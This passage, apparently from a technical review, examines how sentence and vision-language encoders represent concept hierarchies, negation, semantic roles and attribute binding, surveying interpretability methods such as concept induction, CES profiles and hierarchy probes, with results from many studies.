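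The threshold also does not account for how the unit responds to images that don't match its label. All the images of roads activated the unit labeled "road", but so did 74% of the other images. Dalal and colleagues therefore also tested whether activations were significantly higher for images that matched the label.

They compared concept induction with two other ways to choose labels. One gave GPT-4 lists of the objects in positive and negative photographs, and the other, CLIP-Dissect, chose from 20,000 common English words.

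| Method | Units with a confirmed label | Of these, significant | Different confirmed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 14 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 |

Dalal and colleagues emphasize the last column, where concept induction does best. GPT-4 named more units but repeated labels more often. The better method depends on whether the goal is to name as many units as possible or to get a varied set of names.

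The method has also worked on a second collection of photographs and a different network. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) confirmed labels for 32 of 64 units, 29 of them with a significant difference. The 32 units had 24 different labels, and six units shared the label "snowy mountain".

#### What it would take to use logic on sentences

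Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) report in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* that one run of an exact reasoning program could take more than two hours, and a study might need thousands of runs. They therefore used a faster, approximate program. Its output can still need interpretation, since the list for one unit included arms, chairs, floors, lamps, tables and windows, which together suggest a furnished room.

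The larger obstacle for text is that concept induction needs annotated examples. A program could annotate sentences by linking the people, places and things they mention to Wikipedia articles. Single dimensions would be poor candidates for naming, for the reasons given earlier, but the features of a sparse autoencoder might work. The positive set for the "Ajax" feature would contain sentences about a football club, a ship and a Greek hero. No narrow class covers all three, so concept induction would return either a very broad class or a poor fit, which would be a useful sign that the feature mixes meanings.

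### What a fixed graph offers and what it misses

A feature's number identifies it only within the autoencoder that learned it. Feature 7,400 in Shin and Kim's autoencoder responds to reviews of films and albums, but an autoencoder for another encoder would have a different feature at that number and might have none for reviews. A Wikipedia category such as "Viruses" is the same for every encoder, so two people can compare profiles from different models without first matching up features. They must use the same copy of Wikipedia, though, because its editors keep changing the categories.

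SpLiCE's vocabulary and a fixed list of questions could be shared in the same way. The vocabulary has no levels, though, so a user can't ask for a more general answer. The questions have levels but come from a particular collection of texts and a particular language model. Wikipedia's graph combines shared names with adjustable detail, and it existed before anyone used it to explain encoders. (Whether learned features can form a hierarchy of their own is a separate question.)

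A fixed graph leaves out some concepts. Simhi and Markovitch built theirs from a 2020 copy of Wikipedia, which took several days, so a text about a product or event from 2024 can match only older and broader categories. CES always ranks some category first, so its output doesn't show when this happens. The other methods do produce a measure of what they fail to explain, such as the 7.4% of variance that Shin and Kim's features lose.

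CES could provide a similar measure. For vectors of length 1, the square of a concept score is the share of the embedding's squared length that lies along that concept's anchor. A score of 0.96 for Viruses means that its anchor accounts for 92% of the squared length, while a top score of 0.30 means that the closest anchor accounts for only 9%. The embeddings should be centered first, since crowding would otherwise make every category look like a good fit.

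New topics are easy to add because CES accepts any list of names. CES might also capture sentiment. A concept called "Hostile film reviews" would probably score higher for an angry review than for a friendly one, if the encoder places texts with the same tone close together.

Syntax is harder to capture with anchors, and a larger graph would not solve the problem. The embedding of a concept's name can serve as an anchor only if it lies near the embeddings of the concept's examples. This usually works for topics, because the word "virus" and a sentence about viruses have the same subject. But "Sentences that begin with 'there is'" is a phrase about grammar, so the encoder will probably place it near other texts about grammar and not near "There is currently no authoritative voice classification system", one of the sentences that activated Shin and Kim's feature. For a grammatical pattern,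 a number or a way of introducing quotations, the direction has to be learned from examples, as it is with a probe or a sparse autoencoder.

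## Whether encoders represent the hierarchy itself

The hierarchy comes from Wikipedia's editors. The encoder contributes only the similarity between the text and each concept's name, so a profile that lists Viruses and Disease outbreaks doesn't show that the encoder placed the text in a hierarchy. For a given set of concepts, CES would compute the same scores if someone reversed every link in the graph. An encoder may therefore place a text about dogs near the word "animal" without representing the fact that animals include dogs.

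### Why cosine similarity has no direction

An is-a link has a direction, because every dog is an animal but not every animal is a dog. Cosine similarity can't represent that direction, since swapping the two vectors doesn't change the score. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, make the same point about any symmetric measure.

A trained probe can use a rule that isn't symmetric. One option is a bilinear score, which places a matrix $W$ between the two vectors:

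$$s(u,v) = u^\top W v$$

For vectors of length 1, the score $s(u,v) = u^\top W v$ is the cosine if $W$ is the identity matrix. With other matrices, the score can depend on the order of the vectors. Suppose Dogs has the embedding $u = (1, 0)$ and Animals has $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. Their cosine is 0.6 in either order. But if $W$ has a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere, the same embeddings give $s(u,v) = 0.8$ and $s(v,u) = 0$. An encoder's vectors could therefore contain a hierarchy that doesn't affect any CES score in a recognizable way.

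This limit applies to comparisons between two names. A full sentence can state a direction, since an encoder takes word order into account and can give "a dog is an animal" and "an animal is a dog" different embeddings. (Averaging fixed word vectors would give both exactly the same one, because they contain the same words.)

### Requirements for parents and children

Scores across many texts could also indicate which of two concepts is broader. If almost every text that activates Dogs also activates Animals, but many texts activate Animals without Dogs, this suggests that Animals is the broader concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into requirements for learned features. Its parent–child relation is looser than is-a, since a tennis racket counts as a child of tennis, so it suits Wikipedia's topic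 categories.

Two of the requirements concern a parent feature $p$ and its child $c$ on the same input. Activation implication means that the parent should be active when the child is, so $P(p \text{ active} \mid c \text{ active})$ should be close to 1. Activation dominance means that the parent's activation should be at least as strong as the child's when both are active. Dominance only has to hold on average, because a photograph can clearly show a racket without showing whether it is for tennis or squash.

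A child should also be more specific than its parent. Grandien and colleagues measure a feature's specificity by the similarity among the images that activate it. On ImageNet, an image collection with a known hierarchy, the child scored as more specific than its parent for 94% of the links.

They trained six kinds of sparse autoencoder on photographs, using embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2 (an encoder trained on images alone) and internal vectors from Gemma 4 (a language model that also accepts images). A feature counted as active if it was among the 64 strongest for an image. Only one design has a built-in hierarchy. For the others, they linked a parent to a child if the parent was active in at least 90% of the cases where the child was, giving more weight to cases where the child was strongly active. These graphs therefore satisfy activation implication largely by construction, so they have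 to be judged mainly on the other requirements.

The standard autoencoder did fairly well on structure. With CLIP, about a third of its 6,144 features were placed in the graph, children were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings were similar. But the strengths of parents and children were often inconsistent, and most of the hierarchies had only two levels. Only one design regularly produced deeper hierarchies, and it was trained to rebuild each embedding at several levels of sparsity at once.

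Grandien and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to absorption. A sparse autoencoder can use only a few features per image, so once "tennis racket" is active, "tennis" may add little to the rebuilt vector and drop out. They also found a milder form, in which the parent feature stays active but weakens as the child feature gets stronger.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which a child feature can be active only if its parent is. One example from text is a parent feature for marriage, with child features for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. When Grandien and colleagues trained this design on photographs, with 361 parent features and 16 children each, many children had no recognizable meaning and parents were usually more specific than their children, so the activation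 rule does not guarantee that parents and children are related in meaning.

Even a consistent family can be grouped by a shared word. One feature learned from CLIP covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training on captions, which groups visually different things under the word "pool".

### Whether CES scores would meet the requirements

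CES scores can't satisfy activation dominance for every text. A text consisting only of the words "Disease outbreaks" scores 1 on that category, because its embedding is the category's anchor, and less than 1 on Health or any other category with a different anchor. More generally, a child category scores higher than its parent whenever the text lies closer to the child's anchor, which should be common for texts about the child.

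Dominance would also make profiles less useful, because if a parent always scored at least as high as its children, the most general concepts would come first in every profile. CES can rank Viruses first for the virus sentence because cosine similarity is higher when a concept matches the sentence in level of detail as well as in subject. Requiring dominance makes sense for features that indicate whether something is present, but concept scores measure similarity.

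Activation implication is a more reasonable requirement for CES, but it needs a rule for when a concept is active, since every concept gets some score. If only the top concept at each depth counted, the virus sentence might well fail, because Mass media scores higher than Health at depth 1. A fixed threshold can fail too, because similarity can weaken with each is-a link, while the is-a relation holds across any number of links. Suppose a text has a cosine of 0.8 with the anchor for Disease outbreaks, which has a cosine of 0.8 with the anchor for Health. Each cosine corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, so the text and Health can be up to 74 degrees apart, and the text's score on Health could be as low as 0.28. With one more link of the same strength, the lowest possible score is −0.35.

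Giving each concept its own activation threshold could solve this. If Health had a threshold of 0.28 and Disease outbreaks one of 0.8, every text that activated Disease outbreaks would also activate Health. A broad concept would then cover a wide region around its anchor, with narrower concepts inside it. Simhi and Markovitch give each category an anchor but no such region. If an encoder's embeddings lie close together, nearly every text would pass a threshold of 0.28, so the embeddings would need centering first.

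CES avoids absorption because it scores each concept separately. A high score for Viruses can't lower the score for Disease outbreaks, whereas in the earlier two-concept example, sparse weighting reduced the weight of Disease outbreaks to zero.

A direct test would measure how often texts about a category, such as the articles filed under it, also activate its parent. Randomly chosen categories at the parent's depth would serve as a control. If the texts activated true parents no more often than the random categories, the hierarchy around a profile would come entirely from the graph.

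### Category structure in shortened embeddings

Some newer encoders use Matryoshka training, which makes the first part of each vector usable on its own, so a program can save space by keeping, say, the first 64 of 768 numbers. Kim and Joe (2026) argue in *Peeling the Matryoshka* that these early dimensions carry broad category distinctions and that later ones add finer detail.

They tested three such encoders, with 137 million to 600 million parameters, on category names from Wikipedia and from arXiv, a repository of scientific papers. For each name, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbors belonged to the same category. They compared the first dimensions of each vector with the same number of dimensions taken in shuffled order, and with the same number taken from the end. The first dimensions did better than the shuffled ones in 141 of 160 comparisons, and they also did better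 than the last ones. The advantage was largest for short vectors and disappeared at full length, where all three versions contain the same numbers.

The controls show that the early dimensions hold more category information than an equal number of others, roughly as expected from training that makes short vectors usable. If the early dimensions favored broad categories in particular, their advantage would be larger for broad categories than for narrow ones, but the main comparison that Kim and Joe plot covers only the narrowest level.

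Their more direct evidence on hierarchy comes from a measure computed from the shortened vectors without any training. It correctly identified the more general concept in 69.1% of parent–child pairs and 91.3% of pairs at least two levels apart. For siblings, which should be equally general, it gave 50.0%, as expected by chance.

Generality is only part of a hierarchy, though. Sports is more general than Disease outbreaks but doesn't contain it. The measure may also reflect the categories' names, since broad categories often have short, common names. Comparing pairs with names of equal length would help rule this out.

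#### A probe trained on known links

To recover actual parent–child links, Kim and Joe trained a probe called PEEL with about 98,000 parameters, leaving the encoder unchanged. It turns each 768-number embedding into 128 numbers that are zero or higher, arranged so that a parent's numbers are no larger than its child's. The probe measures how badly a pair breaks this rule with a violation score:

$$v(i,j) = \sum_k \max\big(0,\; f_k(i) - f_k(j)\big)^2$$

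Here $f_k(i)$ is the probe's $k$-th output for concept $i$, the proposed parent of $j$. Suppose the probe outputs (0.2, 0.5) for Animals and (0.6, 0.9) for Dogs. The violation is 0 with Animals as the parent and 0.32 with Dogs as the parent, whereas cosine similarity is the same either way.

An algorithm then chooses a parent for every concept, minimizing the total violation without creating loops. For Wikipedia, it also adds other links with low violations, because a category can have several parents.

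Kim and Joe trained the probe on 80% of the parent–child links in their Wikipedia data. A fifth of the wrong examples were true links with parent and child reversed, so the training explicitly taught the probe which way links run. Kim and Joe also split the data by link rather than by concept, so a concept in a held-out link could have appeared in training.

The main measure, Graph F1, compares the recovered graph with the reference by matching concepts that have similar neighborhoods. PEEL scores 0.885 on Wikipedia (8,033 concepts in this test) and 0.931 on 61 arXiv categories. Repeating the training links scores only 0.419 on Wikipedia. But Graph F1 gives credit for a wrong parent if the neighborhoods are similar, and PEEL starts with the correct concept names. A random tree over the same names would show how much of the score comes from the names alone, but Kim and Joe don't report that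 baseline.

Exact links are much harder to recover. On Wikipedia, about 11% of PEEL's links are in the reference graph, and PEEL finds about 11% of the reference links. On arXiv, it finds 18 of 60. Both results are far above chance, and picking parents at random would give about one correct link on arXiv. The arXiv result is the stronger evidence that the probe learned something general, because Kim and Joe trained it without any arXiv links.

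The evidence still doesn't show that the encoder contains one particular hierarchy. When Kim and Joe ran the probe on vectors of different lengths, 99% of concepts changed parents at some point. Mathematics had one child at 64 dimensions, 19 at 256 and 68 at 768. Kim and Joe conclude that each length captures a different hierarchy, but the changes could also mean that many of the parent assignments are unstable.

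### Probes tested on unfamiliar words

A probe can score well by memorizing words. If "animal" is often the parent in the training pairs, the probe can predict that "animal" is the parent in a new pair without comparing the two embeddings. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 study in which a probe recognized links to broader terms with over 90% accuracy when the narrower word had appeared in training. When neither word had appeared, its accuracy was below 60%, close to chance.

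Cao and colleagues therefore kept all forms of a word together, in either the training data or the test data. They trained bilinear probes on nouns in sentences and subtracted the score of the same probe trained on random vectors. To test direction, they counted a pair as correct only if the probe identified the relation in both orders, for example that "bird" is broader than "robin" and "robin" is narrower than "bird". The best result, from the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1, was just 0.18 above the random control.

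They also tested whether probes trained only on direct links could recognize indirect ones, such as the link from "robin" to "animal" through "bird". For Llama, the controlled score stayed above 0.10 for concepts up to six steps apart and fell below zero at nine. The other models scored lower at almost every distance.

Diera and Scherp found a larger gap between probes and cosine similarity. In the later layers of the models they tested, pairs of synonyms and pairs of antonyms had almost the same cosine similarity. Yet a linear probe on Llama 3.1 recognized antonyms with up to 98% accuracy, even though Diera and Scherp also kept training and test words separate. The direction of the hierarchy was harder to recognize. When they reversed the word order and swapped the labels to match, accuracy fell from 88% to 81% for one direction and from 89% to 65% for the other.

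These results come mainly from language models rather than sentence encoders, so the exact numbers may not carry over to CES. They still suggest caution about PEEL's Wikipedia score, because its split allowed concepts to repeat.

### Statements that break a relation

*Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (Babaei Giglou, D'Souza and Auer, 2026) tested full statements instead of names. Its benchmark, AVA, contains 171,007 triplets drawn from 163 ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the classes and relations in a field. Each triplet has a true statement, a paraphrase and a false statement that shares much of the wording. In one example, the true statement is that an online gaming account is a kind of online account, and the false one is that it is a kind of online chat account.

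The language model Qwen3.5 wrote the triplets from small pieces of each ontology. Each triplet contains a true statement, a paraphrase of it and a false version. An encoder passes a triplet if it places the true statement closer to the paraphrase than to the false version, so guessing would score 0.5. In the hard cases, the true and false statements use almost the same words. The test statements came from different ontologies than the training statements.

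| Encoder | All triplets | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.739 | 0.572 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.657 | 0.467 |
| MPNET-base | 0.636 | 0.427 |
| Nomic-embed | 0.602 | 0.363 |
| OpenAI Text-Embedding-3-large | 0.388 | 0.155 |
| Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B | 0.217 | 0.135 |
| MPNET-base after training on AVA | 0.989 | 0.980 |

The 0.135 in the abstract is the weakest encoder's score on the hard cases, though it appears right after the best encoder's 0.739. An encoder that relies on shared words can score below 0.5, which is worse than chance, because the false statement often shares more words with the original than the paraphrase does.

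The best encoder may have had an advantage because it belongs to the same model family as the generator. Babaei Giglou and colleagues acknowledge this and say that using several generators would make the benchmark more reliable.

Training on AVA nearly solved it but did little for related tasks. In one, an encoder had to find the parents of classes in an ontology. When only the top candidate for each class counted, the original MPNET-base found 5.9% of the links in the Gene Ontology, a large biological ontology, and the version that scored 0.989 on AVA found 5.1%. On the Plant Ontology, training raised the share from 10.5% to 12.6%. Gains in matching equivalent classes across ontologies were also mostly small. Babaei Giglou and colleagues conclude that the encoders probably learned to recognize typical changes in the false statements. They also note that finding parents is difficult because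 many candidate classes have similar meanings.

### Reconciling the two results

The results of PEEL and AVA seem to conflict, even for an encoder they share. The 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model is one of the three encoders whose early dimensions carry extra category information, yet it fails 43% of AVA's hard cases.

PEEL compares names using a measure learned from thousands of known links. AVA compares full statements by plain cosine similarity, which depends on every part of the vector, including those that reflect wording and subject. Two statements about gaming accounts are similar in both wording and subject, so the part of the vector that differs between "online account" and "online chat account" may have little effect on the cosine. A trained probe like PEEL's can give that part more weight.

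Like AVA, CES uses plain cosine similarity. By the rank argument, though, a full profile with enough varied anchors preserves the whole embedding. A suitably adjusted probe could therefore produce PEEL's outputs from the concept scores, but a person reading only the top five concept names can't do that calculation.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the encoder uses the structure. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this for language models that had to find paths through small trees. They located the directions that encoded depth and distance in the tree, then removed them while the model was running. Accuracy dropped sharply, far more than when they removed random directions. On mathematical word problems, the effect was weaker but still larger than for random directions. A similar experiment could remove the directions PEEL relies on and check whether the encoder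 gets worse at finding texts from the right category.

### Hierarchies from clustering and from training

Cosine similarity can produce a hierarchy if a program decides which concepts are broader. In *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) repeatedly merged the most similar classes in 13 models that embed both images and text. Each merge created a parent whose vector was the average of its children's vectors. This procedure makes the parents broader, and the encoder determines only which classes are grouped together.

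They named each parent after a nearby concept from a dictionary, much as CES uses anchors. In one tree built from images, bird and deer were grouped under "avifaunal", a word for bird life. The nearest name fit bird but not deer, which is a risk whenever similarity is used in place of containment.

Schwalbe and colleagues compared the trees with three hand-made ontologies. Trees built from text embeddings fitted slightly better than those from image embeddings, by 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Image embeddings were much better for classification, averaging 74% accuracy compared with 52% for text embeddings. Across models, higher accuracy went with a poorer fit to the ontologies. An encoder can separate cats from dogs very well without grouping both under mammals.

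Another option is to train the hierarchy into the encoder. He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Hierarchy Encoders*, retrained existing encoders to place concepts in a ball with hyperbolic geometry, where space grows rapidly enough toward the edge to fit many branches. One part of the training objective groups related concepts, and another pulls broader concepts toward the center. The retrained encoders beat ordinary and fine-tuned ones at predicting which concept contains another and at inferring indirect links from direct ones.

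In such a space, the distance from the center indicates how general a concept is. Cosine similarity does not depend on that distance, so CES would need a different similarity measure to use it. Its profiles would also describe the retrained encoder rather than the original, which might have no comparable order.

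## What the explanations show about understanding meaning

Simhi and Markovitch write that the concepts in their examples reflect "SRoBERTa's understanding of the input text", SRoBERTa being their name for all-distilroberta-v1. They may mean only how the encoder treats the text, but the phrase invites a stronger argument:

1. The encoder places a text near the right concepts.
2. It therefore represents those concepts.
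3. It therefore understands the text.

The premise is often true for broad subjects. For instance, the students who saw only three concept names matched a classifier's choice about three times in four. Neither conclusion follows from that alone.

### Texts and names go through the same encoder

Because the same encoder embeds the text and the concept's name, an error that affects both in the same way can cancel out.

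Suppose someone puts a filter $\sigma$ in front of a good encoder $f$, and the filter swaps words about disease with words about volcanoes. "This is now a very contagious virus" reaches the encoder as "This is now a very explosive volcano", and the category name Viruses reaches it as "Volcanoes". The score of concept name $c$ for text $x$ is then

$$\cos\big(f(\sigma(x)),\, f(\sigma(c))\big)$$

Every vector for a disease comes from words about volcanoes. The profile still looks right because the sentence about an explosive volcano is close to "Volcanoes", so Viruses ranks high for the virus sentence.

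Only a thorough swap would go unnoticed. If the filter left "hospital" unchanged, a sentence about a crowded hospital would score high on "Volcanoes", because the name "Volcanoes" now has the vector that "Viruses" should have.

A more ordinary shared error is matching by wording. The virus sentence, for example, could match Virus taxonomy just because both contain the word "virus". "Half the ward caught it within a week" would be a better test because it shares no words with Disease outbreaks.

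People who know the words can catch many errors that affect only one side. SBERT placed "Manhattan Project" near theatre, and readers who know about the bomb from sources outside the encoder can tell that this is wrong. Someone who had never heard of the Manhattan Project might accept the theatre categories.

Even without shared errors, one good profile is little evidence that an encoder represents a concept. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, give a strict standard for models that match scenes with descriptions. A model recognizes concepts if, in every scene, each concept that is present scores higher than each one that is absent:

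$$\min_{v \text{ present}} s(x, v) \;>\; \max_{v' \text{ absent}} s(x, v')$$

CES probably fails this standard for the virus sentence at depth 3, where viral marketing ranks fifth and some of the 3,467 categories below it are likely to be more relevant. It would be more useful to measure how often the relevant concepts come first across many texts with varied wording.

### Topics and claims

For "The bias in these AI systems presents a serious issue", the top three concepts are Artificial intelligence, Machine learning, and Computing and society. They would fit just as well if the sentence said the bias was harmless.

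The same problem arises with "The vaccine causes the disease" and "The vaccine does not cause the disease", and with "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog". The sentences in each pair have the same topic but make different claims, and understanding them requires telling them apart.

The cosine between two embeddings limits how much their profiles can differ. If both embeddings have length 1 and their cosine is $c$, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$, and no concept score can change by more than that. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.9608 between "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" and the same instruction with "Administer" in place of "Withhold", which gives a distance of 0.28. The encoder used 256 dimensions, so if the anchors pointed evenly in all directions, a typical score would change by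 about $0.28/\sqrt{256}$, or 0.02. That could reorder two concepts with similar scores, but it would probably leave categories about drug trials at the top of both lists.

### Negation

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested eight general-purpose encoders on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. A program added or removed a negation in the first sentence of each pair. Cao then checked whether the original sentence's embedding was closer to that of the altered version or to that of the second sentence in the pair.

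When people had rated the partner as very different from the original sentence, the negation was closer to the original in 99.27% of cases. This is hardly an error, since "The horse is white" has more in common with "The horse is not white" than with an unrelated sentence. Near-paraphrases are a better test, and there the partner was closer than the negation in only 77.25% of cases. For all-roberta-large-v1, a larger relative of the main CES encoder, the figure was 73.8%.

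A harder test combines negations with antonyms, so that a double change can restore the original meaning. The encoder has to pick the right paraphrase from three candidates. The eight encoders averaged 58.6%, while all-roberta-large-v1 got 35.3%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, made more controlled changes. They turned each sentence into a graph of its meaning, edited the graph, and generated a new sentence from it. Across 29 encoders, a negated sentence was at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase in 29% of cases. When a word was replaced with its antonym instead, the figure was 31%.

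#### The effect of shared words

These tests mix similarity in meaning with similarity in wording, because a negation usually keeps most of the original sentence's words and a paraphrase replaces many of them. An encoder may rate the negation as more similar to the original because they share more words.

Frias separated the effects of word overlap and meaning using nine encoder configurations and 20 original sentences. In ordinary examples, a reversed instruction shared about 72% of its distinct words with the original, and a faithful restatement only 6%. The reversal changed the embedding less than the restatement did in all 180 comparisons. When Frias matched the two for word overlap, the reversal changed the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

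The encoders also differed from one another. When a paraphrase and a reversal both had high overlap, the best two encoders scored the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time, depending on the task, while the weakest were close to chance. These figures are rough because the test had only ten sentence pairs for each combination of meaning and overlap, all with a single annotator, but they still count against the idea that encoders simply ignore "not".

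Translation offers another way to control for shared words. In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) altered English sentences and tested whether an encoder placed a translation of the original closer to the original or to the altered version. Most translations share few words with either English sentence, so the altered one has no built-in advantage. The table shows the share of correct choices for five of the 17 encoders, averaged over about 200 languages. Guessing would score 0.5.

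| Encoder | Negation | Swapped roles |
|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.945 | 0.882 |
| LaBSE | 0.896 | 0.903 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.880 | 0.821 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.871 | 0.765 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.715 | 0.682 |

These averages may understate how well the encoders handle English, because languages with little training data lower them. But the Qwen3 models and multilingual-e5-large-instruct were given an instruction to represent every detail, which an ordinary CES user might not include. On another set of texts, accuracy was about 16% lower for paragraphs in which one sentence had changed than for single sentences. A profile of a whole article is therefore even less likely to reflect a single "not".

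#### What "not" does to an embedding

Three studies of models that match text with images or sound looked at negation more directly. One of them, *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), subtracted the text embedding of a concept from the embedding of its negation. The difference was 31% as long as an embedding, and the differences for separate concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. Unrelated directions would average about 0, so "not" adds a similar component to many words.

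Negation can change an embedding much less than a change of subject does. In *The Sound of Absence* (2026), negating a sound changed one model's text embedding only 12% as much as replacing it with another sound. When two texts mentioned the same sounds but negated different ones, their embeddings had a similarity of 0.90. The embedding therefore reflected which sounds a text mentioned much more strongly than it reflected which one was ruled out.

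Results from vision-language models may not apply to sentence encoders. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) found that CLIP's embeddings of captions with and without negation overlapped, while a text-only sentence encoder separated them along a distinct axis.

### Who did what to whom

Sentence encoders do somewhat better with roles than with negation in the *Sentence Smith* test. A sentence with swapped roles was at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase was in 21% of cases, compared with 29% for negation. Michail and colleagues found the opposite for most encoders. Their method can make a sentence odd in ways beyond the swapped roles. In one example, a sentence about tidal forces between galaxies became one about a team "forcing the dark matter of the galaxy to darken".

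Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, used simpler sentences. They started with 94 sentences like "The lawyer saved the author" and wrote a passive version of each, "The author was saved by the lawyer", and a reversed one, "The author saved the lawyer". In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the original was closer to the reversed sentence than to the passive. People who rated the same kinds of pairs judged the original closer to the passive.

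Shared words may explain part of this result too. The reversed sentence has the same words as the original, while the passive adds "was" and "by". But people saw the same words and still treated the roles as more important. The four models were trained only to predict words, not to judge similarity as sentence encoders are, so the result is more relevant to the CES traces of BERT and GPT-2 than to all-distilroberta-v1.

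Denning and colleagues then trained classifiers to decide from the models' vectors whether two sentences had the same roles. They used more varied sentences, such as "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man", so that no simple rule about word order would work. Accuracy was mostly below 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Low accuracy here is only weak evidence that the vectors lack the information. The classifiers were linear and received the difference between two sentence vectors. Suppose one coordinate is 1 when the man is the giver and −1 when the woman is. The difference is 0 if the roles match, and 2 or −2 if they don't. A linear classifier using this coordinate has a single cutoff, which can't separate 0 from both 2 and −2.

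They found clearer evidence inside BERT. An attention head is a part of a transformer that determines how much each token's vector draws on the others. A classifier that used the weights from one head was right 79% of the time. BERT therefore encoded much of the information about who did what to whom, even though this information had little influence on the similarity between its sentence vectors.

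### Which color belongs to which shape

A caption can also list the right concepts but pair them wrongly. "An orange square and a blue triangle" contains the same colors and shapes as "a blue square and an orange triangle". Concept binding is the ability to keep track of which concepts go together.

Addition alone can't do this. If a scene's vector is the sum of vectors for its colors and shapes, both captions give

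$$u_{\text{orange}} + u_{\text{square}} + u_{\text{blue}} + u_{\text{triangle}}$$

Multiplying each object's color by its shape before adding can give the two captions different results. Suppose we use single numbers instead of vectors, with orange as 1, blue as 2, square as 4 and triangle as 6. Adding all four numbers gives 13 for both captions. Multiplying first gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 6 = 16 for the orange square and blue triangle, and 2 × 4 + 1 × 6 = 14 for the blue square and orange triangle.

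Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested how well CLIP binds attributes to objects in computer-generated scenes. Given an image, CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped between objects. It was right 50% to 56% of the time on three datasets, about the same as guessing. Yet linear probes on CLIP's text embeddings predicted the color or other attribute of a given object with 99% to 100% accuracy, even for object-attribute pairs that were not in the training data.

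For CLIP's text embeddings, which scored about 100%, a fairer baseline is 85% rather than the 12% expected from guessing among eight colors. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders just to list which attributes were present, and probes on those encoders' text embeddings still reached 85%. They also showed that a linear transformation of CLIP's text embeddings improved the matching of images and captions, so CLIP's similarity scores did not use information that the embeddings already contained.

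Uselis and colleagues located this information more precisely. For texts about two objects, a sum of concept vectors explained up to 84% of the variance in CLIP's embeddings. After they subtracted that sum, a probe for individual concepts fell from 100% accuracy to 6%, but a probe for whole objects fell only from 100% to 99%. The information about pairs was therefore in the small part of the embedding that the sum didn't explain. (Some of it doesn't depend on training, since the object probe reached 60% on an untrained text encoder.)

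CLIP also seems to have no general rule for forming pairs, since small networks trained to predict its embeddings from lists of colors and shapes did badly on new combinations. This doesn't seem to be an unavoidable limit of using a single vector. Uselis and colleagues trained other models from scratch on artificial scenes, and these recognized new combinations almost perfectly once the training data covered enough of the possible objects (about 30% to 40% when there were 2,500 or more). A formula with products described those models best.

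### Missing information and hidden information

Two sentences can have the same concept profile either because the embedding has lost the difference between them or because the profile doesn't show it. For example, averaging fixed word vectors discards word order, so no probe or concept set can recover it from the embedding.

In current encoders, the difference is often there but has little effect on cosine similarity. Cao showed this for negation by giving each dimension $k$ a weight:

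$$w_k = \frac{e^{a\bar v_k}}{\sum_i e^{a\bar v_i}}$$

Here $\bar v_k$ is the average amount by which dimension $k$ makes a text more similar to its paraphrase than to its negation, and $a$ controls the strength of the weighting. The encoder stays the same. With weights learned from 200 examples, the eight encoders' average on the harder test rose from 59% to 74%, and all-roberta-large-v1 rose from 36% to 45%. The method can only rescale existing dimensions, so a probe that can use any direction might recover more.

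By the rank argument, a full profile can preserve this information too, but a short list of concept names doesn't show it.

The choice of concepts can also hide a difference in meaning. Wikipedia has no category for negated sentences, so an anchor for negation, as for other grammatical patterns, would have to come from examples, such as the average difference between the embeddings of negated and plain sentences. Even this anchor would show only that a text contains a negation, not what it negates. "The vaccine is new and does not cause the disease" and "The vaccine is not new and causes the disease" might well get the same score.

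Another solution is to change the encoder. Opitz and colleagues describe S3BERT, which trains separate parts of an embedding to reflect aspects of meaning such as negation, roles and number. It can show, for example, that "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" are similar in their concepts but differ in quantity. Because this requires further training, the explanations apply to the new encoder rather than the original. The parts of the embedding can also be interpreted only when comparing two texts.

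A probe can help show whether information is missing from the embedding or only from the short list of top concepts, if its test sentences use new words and it has a suitable control. If the probe succeeds but the top concepts don't change, the information is in the embedding and the short list leaves it out. If the probe fails, the information may be missing from the embedding, or the probe may be too simple to find it.

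### Meaning as a link to the world

Even an encoder that passed all these tests might not understand anything, depending on what meaning is. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the problem by imagining someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition would lead to more unfamiliar symbols. Harnad argued that at least some symbols must be connected to things through perception, a connection he called grounding.

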